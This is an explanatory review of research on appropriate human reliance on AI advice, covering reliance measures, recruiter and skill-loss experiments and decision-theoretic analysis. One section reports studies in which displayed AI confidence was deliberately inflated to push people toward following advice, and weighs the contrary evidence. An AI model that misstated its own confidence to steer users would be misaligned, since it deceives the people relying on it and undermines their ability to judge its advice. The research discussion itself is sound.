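# Trade-offs between calibrated trust and team performance, creativity and speed in human-AI collaboration

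## What appropriate reliance means and how it is measured

Appropriate reliance means following the advice of an artificial intelligence (AI) system when it is right and keeping to one's own judgement when it is wrong. The idea grew out of research on autopilots, ships' navigation systems and factory controllers, and researchers now apply it to medical diagnosis, lending, hiring and everyday questions to chatbots. It is distinct from team performance, which is the quality or quantity of what the person and the AI produce together, and from the speed and originality of the work. A design that improves reliance can leave these other outcomes unchanged or make them worse.

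In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person judged sixteen reviews and earned a small bonus for every right answer. For each review, they made an initial judgment, then saw an AI system's prediction and could change their answer. When a participant thinks a review is genuine and the AI predicts it is fake, switching corrects a mistake if the review is fake but creates one if it is genuine. To decide, participants had the text, the AI's prediction and, in one of the two groups, highlighted words that showed what drove the prediction.

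### Trust, reliance and confidence

Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004) gave the field much of its vocabulary. The review opens with two opposite kinds of failure. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. Lee and See use the older terms misuse and disuse for these failures. Studies of AI advice mostly use over-reliance (accepting wrong output) and under-reliance (rejecting correct output).

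Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is exposed to loss. Reliance is a behaviour, such as accepting, editing or rejecting the agent's output. Attitudes influence intentions and intentions influence behaviour, but other factors also affect what people do. An operator may trust a machine and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on. Schemmer and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which a customer distrusts the bank's adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best option available. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) state in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance.

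A trust questionnaire is a poor substitute for a record of what people did. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between what people said about relying on an AI system and how often they followed its advice, so the questionnaire accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. In the hotel-review experiment, average trust was almost identical in the two groups (4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale), but the group with highlighted words followed correct advice noticeably more often.

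Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Trust above that level is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. They also define resolution, which is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. If an AI gets 80 cases in 100 right and its user expects about that many, her trust is calibrated overall, but this doesn't help her find the 20 errors. To rely on the AI appropriately, she needs trust that rises and falls with its correctness from case to case.

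Calibrated confidence is a property of the AI's stated probabilities and is separate from the user's trust. If an AI gives a batch of answers a probability of 80% and 80% of them turn out to be right, its confidence at that level is calibrated. A user can ignore such figures, or trust an AI to the right degree when it states none. People's own confidence can also be miscalibrated, even when the AI's is not. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, asked 400 participants how sure they were before and after they saw advice from the language model GPT-4o. In some conditions, participants' confidence rose more after a wrong choice about whether to rely on the advice than after a right one.

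### The two-stage experiment

Reliance is observable, but counting how often people accept advice is little help in judging whether their reliance is appropriate. Schoeffer and colleagues use the example of an AI that is right on 7 of 10 yes-or-no decisions. A person who accepts 7 of its recommendations and overrides the other 3 can get anywhere from 4 to 10 decisions right, depending on which 7 she accepts.

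Comparing the participant's final answer with the AI's is not enough either. If the reader of the hotel review ends on "fake" and the AI predicted "fake", she may have followed the AI, or she may have thought so all along. To address this, Schemmer and colleagues used a method from psychological research on human advice, in which the participant answers alone, sees the advice, and answers again. The first answer is evidence of what she would have done without the AI.

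Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases where the person's first answer matches the advice, because an unchanged answer doesn't show whether the person relied on the advice or on their own judgment. When there are two options, the remaining disagreements fall into four cells.

| | Person switches to the AI's answer | Person keeps her first answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, first answer wrong | Useful reliance | Under-reliance |
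| AI wrong, first answer right | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |

Each row yields one measure. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) comes from the top row and relative self-reliance (RSR) from the bottom row:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{switches to a right AI answer}}{\text{cases where the AI was right and the first answer wrong}}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{right first answers kept}}{\text{cases where the AI was wrong and the first answer right}}$$

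Under-reliance is 1 − RAIR, and over-reliance is 1 − RSR. A person who scored 1 on both measures would rely on the AI perfectly. Schemmer and colleagues regard this as a theoretical goal, partly because some AI errors are random, with no sign a person could detect.

In their experiment, participants who saw only the AI's verdict had a RAIR of 30% and an RSR of 72%. The low RAIR means they passed up seven of every ten chances to let the AI correct them. Highlighting the words that had weighed most in the verdict raised RAIR to 39%, a gain at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05). RSR was 69%, which was not a significant change. The AI was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers picked reviews so that it was right on exactly half of them. Some stubbornness was reasonable given that selection and the fact that participants were told nothing about the AI's accuracy.

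Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) are reported together because people can raise RAIR simply by following the AI more often, which lowers RSR. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations with examples produced a higher RAIR than explanations that only listed the features behind a prediction, but a lower RSR than no explanation. A single combined score would hide this difference. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7% of the time) than without them (40.0%), and the paper cautions against concluding that explanations helped participants tell good advice from bad.

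Schoeffer and colleagues point out two limitations of the two-stage design: many decisions outside the laboratory involve no independent first answer, and people may anchor on the answer they have just given. Bo and colleagues defend the design because online participants who see the advice together with the question have little reason to engage, which can artificially inflate over-reliance. Both points are plausible, and together they imply that the choice of design affects how much over-reliance a study measures. A required first answer is one kind of cognitive forcing function, an interface step that makes a person think before accepting AI output, and designers use such steps to reduce over-reliance. Two-stage experiments therefore probably understate how much people over-rely on tools that show the AI's answer straight away.

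### One hundred decisions

An example shows how the measures relate to the team's result. Suppose a person and an AI each answer 100 two-option questions. They agree on 70, of which they get 60 right and 10 wrong. They disagree on the other 30, where the AI is right on 20 and the person on 10. Alone, the person would get 70 right and the AI 80. With perfect reliance, the person would choose the right answer in every disagreement, and the team would get 90 right, missing only the 10 questions that both get wrong.

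With interface design A, people follow the AI on 18 of the 20 disagreements where it is right and on 8 of the 10 where it is wrong. With design B, they follow it on 14 of the 20 and 4 of the 10. Over-reliance falls from 80% to 40%, but the number of right answers stays at 80 (60 + 18 + 2 with design A and 60 + 14 + 6 with design B).

Design B prevents four errors of over-reliance and causes four of under-reliance. RSR rises by 40 points and RAIR falls by only 20, but twice as many cases stand behind RAIR. For any two-option task in which people keep the answers that the AI confirms, the arithmetic is:

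$$\text{right answers} = \text{both right} + \text{RAIR} \times \text{only AI right} + \text{RSR} \times \text{only person right}$$

In this example, a one-point increase in RAIR improves team performance as much as a two-point increase in RSR. This ratio depends on which mistakes the AI and its users make, so it differs between AIs and between groups of users. If the AI improves while its users stay the same, the cases where only the AI is right become relatively more common, and each percentage point of under-reliance reduces team performance more than a point of over-reliance.

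Design B makes people clearly better at spotting the AI's errors, but they lose the benefit because they also become more reluctant to follow the AI, which is right in two out of three disagreements. These two effects correspond to the two root causes of inappropriate reliance that Bo and colleagues name: a failure to tell when to follow the AI, and a poor overall rate of following it. Guo and colleagues treat the problem formally in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024). With design A, people follow the AI on 26 of the 30 disagreements and get 20 of the 30 right. If they had chosen those 26 at random, they would have got about 19 right. With design B, they follow the AI on 18 and again get 20 right, compared with 16 if they had chosen at random.

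Design B would still score much higher on some summary measures. Bo and colleagues, for example, divide the rate at which people follow right advice by the rate at which they follow wrong advice. That ratio is about 1.1 for design A and 1.75 for design B, even though the team results are identical.

Schemmer and colleagues also propose a pass-or-fail test, in which people display appropriate reliance only if the team does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Other researchers call that result complementary performance. Both designs fail the test because 80 right answers only equal the AI's score alone, and the participants in the hotel-review experiment failed it too. However, this definition makes it impossible to test whether appropriate reliance improves team performance, because the answer is yes by definition. If "appropriate reliance" refers to the case-by-case behaviour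 and "complementary performance" to the result, the experiments on accuracy can test whether one leads to the other.

People's actual reliance on advice can fall far short of perfect reliance. Bo and colleagues gave participants hard logical-reasoning questions from the American law-school admission test, with advice that was right half the time. Participants got 36.0% right alone and 46.1% after seeing the advice. They would have got 62.1% if they had chosen the right answer whenever either their own answer or the advice was correct.

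### Why over-reliance rates do not compare

Over-reliance sounds like one quantity, but studies divide by different things. The table applies three denominators in current use to the 100 decisions.

| Wrong advice followed, as a share of | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| cases where the AI was wrong and the person's first answer right | 8 of 10 = 80% | 4 of 10 = 40% |
| all cases where the AI was wrong | 18 of 20 = 90% | 14 of 20 = 70% |
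| all decisions | 18 of 100 = 18% | 14 of 100 = 14% |

People's behaviour is the same in every row, yet one paper could report over-reliance of 80% and another 18% for the same people using the same interface. The size of the improvement also varies, with design B halving over-reliance in the first row and cutting it by less than a quarter in the others.

The disputed cases are the 10 questions that the person and the AI both get wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, compare the competing definitions and show that an older approach counts such cases as over-reliance, while the approach of Schemmer and colleagues leaves them out. Schemmer and colleagues see a moral difference between cases where an AI talks someone out of a right answer and cases where the person could not have solved the problem anyway. That seems a good reason to separate the cases,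 but a weaker reason to discard them. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes, citing earlier research, that people can scrutinize an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion, so the person might have caught the mistake if the AI had not confirmed it.

Measuring reliance as a share of all decisions, as Schoeffer and colleagues do, has a different weakness: the result depends heavily on how often the AI errs. If the AI is wrong on 14% of cases, users can wrongly accept its advice in at most 14% of decisions, however gullible they are. If researchers select the cases so that the same AI is wrong half the time, that maximum rises to 50%.

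When a task has more than two possible answers, researchers must make further choices about what counts as reliance. In the law-school questions, which had five options, a participant could switch from one wrong answer to another that the AI suggested. Bo and colleagues count this as over-reliance, although it doesn't change the participant's score. For numerical answers they use the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves from her first estimate towards the AI's, divided by the distance between the two estimates. Someone who first guesses that a jar holds 600 beans, sees the AI's estimate of 800 and settles on 720 has a weight of advice of 0.6. Whether this counts as reliance depends on the threshold the researcher chooses. When Bo and colleagues counted any weight above 0.01 as reliance, participants relied on the AI in 79.7% of trials. The figure was 60.7% with a threshold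 of 0.5 and 32.7% with a threshold of 0.99.

### Current practice

Raees and Papangelis found 22 experiments published since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour and met their criteria. Twenty used a two-stage or multi-stage design, so recording participants' first answer has become standard. The choice of measures is less consistent. Thirteen studies report over-reliance but only eight report under-reliance, and measuring only over-reliance would make design B look like a clear improvement. Ten report RAIR and nine report RSR.

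Sixteen report the accuracy of final decisions, which in the example shows that the two designs tie but doesn't explain why. Eight report the switch fraction, which He, Kuiper and Gadiraju define in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) as the share of initial disagreements in which the user switches to the AI's answer. In the example, it would be 87% for design A and 60% for design B. People therefore follow the AI less with design B, but the switch fraction doesn't show whether they should.

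Studies even use conflicting terms for the same behavior. Two of the 22 studies take what Raees and Papangelis call the dominance view, which concerns how strongly a technology influences its users, whether helpfully or harmfully. Under this view, a person who switches from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one shows "beneficial over-reliance". Schemmer and colleagues call the same behavior correct AI reliance. Readers can therefore interpret a reported rate only if the study states which cases it counted, what total it divided them by, and whether participants answered before seeing the AI's answer.

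The evidence also covers a narrower range of situations than those in which people now use AI. Participants were lay people or crowdworkers in 20 of the 22 studies, and seven studies used a simulated AI. Most tasks were classifications with a fixed right answer, which the measures require. Raees and Papangelis list generative AI, whose output often has no single correct version, among the least explored areas. Personal and moral advice and creative work also often lack a single correct answer. In creative work, people edit more than they accept or reject, and collective diversity (how much different people's outputs vary) can matter as much as the quality of each output.

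## The case for making appropriate reliance the goal

Appropriate reliance matters when a person and an AI disagree. In the example of 100 decisions, someone who always follows the AI gets 80 right, and someone who never does gets 70. Following it at random in some of the disagreements gives a score between the two. The team can score above 80 only if the person is better than chance at choosing when to follow the AI, and any team that outperforms both its members needs some of this ability. This ability is also much of the reason for keeping a person in the process, since someone who approves everything has no real control.

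Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. Suppose the 100 questions are medical scans, and in all 30 disagreements the AI gives the all-clear while the doctor suspects disease. Following the AI when it is wrong means missing a disease, and overriding it when it is right means ordering a needless test. Among the disagreements, design A leads to 8 missed diseases and 2 needless tests, and design B to 4 missed diseases and 6 needless tests. Both teams are right 80 times, but most patients would prefer design B. If instead the AI suspected disease and the doctor did not, design A would be safer. The argument therefore supports weighting each kind of error by the harm it causes, which will not always mean reducing over-reliance.

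Other arguments concern the long-term effects of reliance. Accepting an AI's output unread does no harm while the output is right, but people may keep doing it in cases the AI handles badly. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) distinguishes single failures of judgement from overdependence, a pattern of using algorithms in place of one's own judgement and learning. People who let an AI do their thinking may lose the skill and the motivation to solve problems alone. The paper warns of "a negative feedback loop of diminishing ability to calibrate appropriate trust", in which people who can no longer check an AI's work have less and less basis to decide when to trust it.

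### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua's 2022 working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* puts the worry about attention into an economic model. A recruiter receives an AI's signal about a candidate and can either act on it or make an effort to find out the truth. She makes the effort only if her chance of a mistake is high enough to justify it. Suppose avoiding the effort is worth a tenth as much to her as a right decision, so she checks only when that chance is above 10%. If the AI leaves her 85% sure, she checks and decides correctly. If a better AI leaves her 93% sure, she doesn't check and is wrong 7% of the time. Improving the AI can therefore increase the number of mistakes, though they become rare once it is accurate enough.

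To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each. He paid them their usual rate, about $40 an hour on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. They had to choose whom to interview for a software engineering job based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that includes maths scores, so every decision had a right answer. He randomly assigned each recruiter to work without AI or with an AI that was right always, about 85% of the time, or about 75% of the time. He told those with an AI how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were practice with feedback. The analysis covers the other 32 and leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

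For each AI, the table shows the average for recruiters without AI plus that AI's estimated effect. The score combines each decision with the recruiter's stated confidence in it.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Right decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Score with confidence (1–10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
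| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

Recruiters spent about 11 seconds less on each application with the 85% AI than with the 75% AI, a clear difference. The number of clicks, Dell'Acqua's second measure of effort, did not differ significantly. His headline result is that recruiters with the worse AI were more accurate. This holds at the edge of significance for the score that includes confidence (p = 0.06, or 0.05 with more controls), but the two groups' rates of right decisions did not differ significantly (p = 0.52). Most of the benefit of the 75% AI came from experienced recruiters. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking", which fits the data on time much better than the data on accuracy.

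Even the data on time can be read another way. Recruiters with the 85% AI took about as long as recruiters with no AI, so the unusual group is the one that slowed down with the 75% AI. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, adds that besides giving different percentages, the instructions described the better AI as performing "very well" with "a few mistakes" and the worse one as performing "well" with "some mistakes". This wording may have caused part of the effect.

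Collins's main criticism is that the 85% AI would have been right 85% of the time on its own. The recruiters' changes lowered that to about 74%. By this measure they should have followed the AI more, and so should the recruiters with the perfect AI, who overrode it on about 15% of applications. In Dell'Acqua's model, effort always reveals the truth, but recruiters working without an AI were right only 72.3% of the time. More attention would have helped the recruiters using the AI only if they had focused it on the cases the AI got wrong.

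The experiment is reasonable evidence that people work faster when they believe their AI is better, but weak evidence that they decide worse as a result. It also complicates the case for calibrated trust, because Dell'Acqua told the recruiters how accurate their AI was. In his model, people who view the AI accurately make more mistakes than people who underestimate it, because those who underestimate it keep checking. If the model is right, an accurate view of the AI isn't enough to keep people attentive, and he suggests stronger incentives or more engaging tasks.

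### Skill after AI use

The claim that people lose the ability to check has better experimental support, at least over short periods. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, one group worked through 12 fraction problems with the language model GPT-5 in a sidebar, and the other worked alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. People who had used the AI solved 57% of them and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so the researchers treat skipping as a sign that people had stopped trying.

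Part of that gap may be an artefact, because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, and weak participants could pass that test by copying from the AI. When they repeated the experiment with a larger sample and screened people beforehand, the gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the group that had used AI answered 76% of questions correctly and skipped 8%, compared with 89% and 1% for the group that had not.

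*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found a similar loss among programmers. The trial randomly assigned developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI help. The 52 participants, mostly junior engineers, completed two coding tasks and then took a quiz (InfoQ, 2026). Those who had used AI scored about 0.74 standard deviations lower (p = 0.010) and were not significantly faster (*When the Scaffold Stays On*, 2026). Shen and Tamkin describe the skills at risk, including reading and debugging code, as the ones people need to supervise AI.

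How people use the AI seems to matter a great deal. In the second fraction experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the AI. In the programming trial, developers who asked conceptual questions scored 65% or higher on the quiz, while those who had the AI write the code scored below 40%. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that, in a logic puzzle experiment, later skill was more closely associated with how much people kept reasoning independently than with how often they asked for help.

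None of these comparisons is randomized. Participants chose how to use the AI, and people who ask for hints may be better learners anyway. The strongest evidence that the AI's design affects learning comes from an experiment in high-school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues (2025). According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), unrestricted AI improved students' practice results but lowered their later unaided performance, while an AI tutor that guided them step by step avoided most of the harm.

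It is less clear how long such effects last. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after a session of 10 to 15 minutes and say they can't tell whether the loss persists for hours or days. They cite a trial by Barcaui (2025) that found lasting losses among undergraduates after AI-assisted coursework. But *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cites Karny and colleagues (2024), who found immediate benefits from AI and no later loss of skill.

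The best-known evidence from professional work is not randomized. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced a system that highlights growths. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the change and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The review notes that a different mix of patients or seasonal variation could explain the fall. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that training with such a system improved trainees' later work, in a study of only six doctors.

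Surveys are even weaker evidence. Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed knowledge workers, who reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used generative AI. Liu and colleagues describe this survey as correlational, along with a study of AI use and critical thinking by Gerlich (2025). Saving effort is one of the main reasons to use a tool, and people who say a task took less thought may still be able to do it themselves. People who think less about their work may also be more willing to give it to an AI. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, concludes that existing measurements cannot show whether AI erodes skill across the population, because usage records contain tasks and outputs but no tests of what users can do alone.

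These results support the goal of appropriate reliance less directly than its advocates suggest. In the fraction experiments, the researchers had given the AI the correct solution to every problem, so participants who copied its answers were relying on it appropriately. They still tended to do worse later. Protecting skill therefore requires people to do some of the work themselves even when the AI is right. Advocates can plausibly reply that people who lose the skill won't be able to rely on AI appropriately in future, but this makes practice a goal in its own right, and practice sometimes conflicts with accepting good advice today.

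### Judging reliance without hindsight

Critics also object that researchers can judge which reliance was appropriate only once they know the answers. Suppose an AI is right on 85% of a type of case, its user is right on 60%, and nothing distinguishes the cases the AI gets wrong. Her best policy is to follow the AI every time, but a researcher will record over-reliance whenever the AI is wrong and her first answer was right. She could have avoided those errors only by luck, and no one could reach a perfect score on RAIR and RSR under these conditions.

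Fok and Weld (2023) proposed judging the user's strategy instead of the outcome. Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman turn that idea into a calculation in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. For each case, they need the person's own answer, the AI's answer and the final choice. They compare the person with an imaginary rational user who sees the same case and both answers, and chooses between the answers knowing how likely each is to be right in cases of that kind.

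To see how it works, suppose that the 30 disagreements in the earlier example come in two kinds that users can tell apart. The AI is right on 17 of 20 ordinary questions but only 3 of 10 unusual ones. The calculation for design A then has four steps:

1. Find the best score without looking at individual cases. The rational user would always follow the AI and get 80 right. This is the baseline, $R_\varnothing$.
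2. Find the best score when she does look. She follows the AI on the ordinary questions and her own answer on the unusual ones, which gives 17 + 7 right answers in the disagreements and 84 in total. This is the benchmark, $R$. Combining the person and the AI can add at most 4 right answers to the baseline.
3. Make the rational user follow the AI as often as real people did, but let her choose the cases. People using design A followed it in 26 disagreements. She would follow it on all 20 ordinary questions and 6 of the unusual ones, and expect 81.6 right answers. This is $R^m$.
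4. Compare these figures with the real team's score, $B$, which is 80. The drop from 84 to 81.6 comes from following the AI at the wrong rate, and the drop from 81.6 to 80 comes from following it in the wrong cases.

Guo and colleagues call these drops reliance loss and discrimination loss, and divide each by the most that collaboration could add:

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{R - R_\varnothing} \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{R - R_\varnothing}$$

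For design A, reliance loss is 60% and discrimination loss is 40%. With design B, people follow the AI in 18 disagreements. A rational user limited to that number would expect 82.6 right answers, so reliance loss falls to 35% and discrimination loss rises to 65%. The two teams have the same score but need different help. Design A's users follow the AI in 87% of disagreements, but the best rate is 67%, so they should start by following it less. Design B's users, at 60%, are close to the best rate and mainly need help recognizing the unusual questions. Their higher discrimination loss doesn't mean they are worse judges, because someone who follows the AI almost every time has few chances to pick the wrong cases.

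This answers much of the objection. The target is 84 right answers, not the 90 that someone with perfect hindsight could reach, so people aren't blamed for errors they couldn't have detected. The framework can also score decisions by their consequences, so a missed disease can count for more than a needless test. If the person and the AI are equally likely to be right, the framework penalizes neither choice.

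Guo and colleagues used the method to reanalyze earlier experiments, including work by Bansal and colleagues (2021), who gave people law-school admission questions with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. The teams did better than either the people or the AI alone, but adding explanations brought no further improvement, and Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but found that this accounted for very little of the lost performance. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Telling people how accurate the AI is overall would therefore help little, and Guo and colleagues suggest explanations that help users see where it is likely to fail.

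They also reanalysed a study of fake hotel reviews by Lai and Tan (2019), in which the AI was consistently better than the participants. Even a rational user would have gained almost nothing by consulting the participants' own answers. Appropriate reliance could not have made those teams much better than the AI alone, so their failure to beat it is weak evidence against appropriate reliance as a goal.

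Hindsight can still affect the target through the data. Researchers have to estimate how likely the AI is to be right in each kind of case, which is difficult when every case is a different piece of text. Guo and colleagues calculate their main figures as if the rational user knew the recorded outcomes, which sets the target too high. They also calculate a lower target by grouping similar cases, and report that their conclusions hold. Their finding that people in the law-school experiment mostly followed the AI on the wrong questions is therefore more secure than any exact figure for the loss.

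The framework also assumes that the final answer is either the person's or the AI's. This works for a diagnosis with two options, but not for a numerical estimate that falls between the person's and the AI's, or a draft that the person rewrites.

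## The case for putting team results first

Hospitals, lenders and employers adopt AI to get better decisions, and appropriate reliance matters to them mainly because it should improve those decisions. In the example of 100 decisions, design B halved over-reliance but the team still got 80 right, so an employer who paid for it would gain little unless some errors do more harm than others. On this view, calibrated trust is a means to better decisions. A designer who knows how people use advice may get better results by allowing for their mistakes than by representing the AI faithfully and hoping they respond well.

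Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, set out the theory behind this. Suppose a person follows an AI only if its stated confidence is more than ten percentage points above her own. She is 70% sure that a painting is Baroque, and the AI is 75% confident that it is from the Renaissance. If both figures are calibrated, the AI's answer is more likely to be right, but she keeps her own. If the AI's stated confidence were inflated to 81%, she would switch to the better answer.

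Changing a number on a screen is much easier for the designer than changing how thousands of people weigh advice. She can also argue that people may misunderstand even an accurate figure. Vodrahalli and colleagues suggest that people may not fully grasp what 70% confidence means, because probability is hard to understand intuitively, and that a modified figure could work as a nudge.

### Showing more confidence than the AI has

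They tested the idea on four tasks, each with 32 two-choice questions. Participants judged which of two periods a painting came from, which of two American cities a photograph showed, whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic, and which of two income levels a person described in census data had. They answered on a slider, with one answer at each end and complete uncertainty in the middle. A marker then showed the advice on the slider, and participants could move their answer. Their bonus rose with confidence in right answers and fell with confidence in wrong ones.

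The researchers created the advice by averaging the answers of an earlier group who had worked without help, not by using an AI model. These averages stood in for an AI that was more confident on easy questions than on hard ones. The advice was roughly calibrated, as its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about seven percentage points on average. In the first round of data collection, with 49 to 79 people per task, participants improved with this advice but remained less accurate than the advice itself.

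| | People alone | People after advice | Advice alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 63.7% | 75.5% | 90.1% |
| Cities | 70.7% | 77.1% | 87.5% |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 76.1% | 78.1% |
| Census | 70.1% | 73.6% | 78.1% |

The researchers used these answers to build a two-part model of how people respond to advice. The activation part estimates the probability that a person will move the slider at all, which happened in roughly half of all cases. The integration part estimates how far they will move it if they do. Both are small neural networks that take in the person's first answer, the confidence of the advice, whether the advice agrees with that answer, and details such as age, education and opinion of AI. On data held back for testing, the integration part explained 73% of the variation in how far people moved the slider. People moved it furthest when the advice was confident and contradicted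 their first answer.

Next, they looked for a way of altering the displayed confidence that would lead to the best final answers according to this model. They used the formula:

$$g(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\operatorname{sign}(A)\,(\alpha|A| + \beta)}}$$

Here $A$ is the log odds of the AI's original probability $p$, the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. It is zero at 50%, positive when the AI favours one answer and negative when it favours the other. The displayed probability is $g(A)$. The parameter α controls how steeply the displayed confidence rises with the real confidence, and β adds a fixed amount in the direction the AI already favours. With α = 1 and β = 0, the displayed probability equals $p$. Neither parameter can change which answer the AI recommends.

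Suppose the AI rates a painting 60% likely to be from the Renaissance, with α = 1 and β = 1. The odds are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5, and the natural logarithm of 1.5 is about 0.41. Adding β gives 1.41, which converts back to a probability of 80%. The same settings turn 90% into 96% and 51% into 74%. The exaggeration is largest where the real confidence is lowest, so a near-guess and a strong recommendation look more alike.

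The researchers chose the values of α and β that minimized their model's predicted error in people's final answers. The fitted β was large, which suggests that people make little use of advice below a certain level of confidence. The researchers used the same two values for all participants.

They then recruited 50 new Americans for each task and randomly showed each person either the original or the altered confidence. Accuracy rose more with the altered version on nearly all the tasks. To see whether the result held elsewhere, they used the same formula with 50 British participants on each of two tasks. Final accuracy was 8.5 percentage points higher with the altered confidence on the paintings and 1.7 points higher on the cities, or 5.2 points overall. Each group had only about 25 people, so the figures for single tasks are very uncertain, but the combined American and British results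 show a statistically significant gain in accuracy (p = 0.009).

The gain is probably real in this setting, but there is little sign that people got better at telling good advice from bad. In a further test with 100 people, one group saw the same high confidence on every painting, whatever the real figure. Adjusted for people's first answers, accuracy rose by 29.1 points in that group, 28.5 points with the fitted formula and 19.0 points with the original confidence. The groups had between 23 and 28 members, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that exaggerating the confidence worked mostly by making people follow a better adviser more often. In the decision-theoretic framework, this means it reduced reliance loss but may not have reduced discrimination loss. Even with the fitted formula, people in this test got only 82.7% right, compared with about 90% for the advice alone.

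According to the paper, the researchers told participants that the advice was about 80% accurate on each task, but it was closer to 90% on the paintings and cities. This may also have led participants to underrate the advice, so some of the benefit of exaggeration may have come from correcting that understatement.

Vodrahalli and colleagues describe the method as "not currently suitable for practical use" and present the experiment as a reason to consider the user when optimizing an AI.

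### A contrary result

There seems to be no direct replication, and the closest later experiment suggests the opposite. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 126 people matched photographs to New York, Chicago or San Francisco with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI displayed an average confidence of 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Its advice raised people's accuracy by 11.9 points when its confidence was calibrated, but by 7.2 when it was too high and 6.5 when it was too low. People with the overconfident AI accepted more wrong advice, and people with the underconfident AI rejected more correct advice.

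The two results are compatible. Vodrahalli and colleagues predicted the largest gains for tasks where the advice was far better than the people receiving it, and on such tasks almost any push towards the advice helps. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, participants got 65% right alone, and the AI was only about five points better. When the two are that close, following the AI more often gains little, and the team's result depends on following it in the right cases. Calibrated confidence helps more with that choice than confidence that is ten points too high everywhere.

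Exaggerating an AI's confidence would also do harm where people already follow it too much, as they did in the law-school experiment by Bansal and colleagues. A designer who puts results first would accept this. In the theory of Vodrahalli and colleagues, underconfident advice is sometimes the better choice, depending on which mistakes people make. The disagreement is therefore about how often designers know enough to depart safely from the true figure.

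### Robots that plan around trust

A designer can also influence trust without displaying a number, for example by choosing the order of a robot's tasks. In the experiments in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2020), a person and a robot arm clear a table of three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Each time the robot reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or pick up the object herself.

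| | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot drops it | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A person who thinks the robot has a 60% chance of handling the glass without dropping it should step in, because letting it try is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 9 = −1.8 points on average. At 90%, letting it try is worth 1.8 points, and the break-even point is 75%. With a bottle, a failed attempt loses no points, so the person can let the robot try at any level of trust. In the experiments, the robot could handle every object and never dropped one, so the team missed points it could have earned each time a person stepped in.

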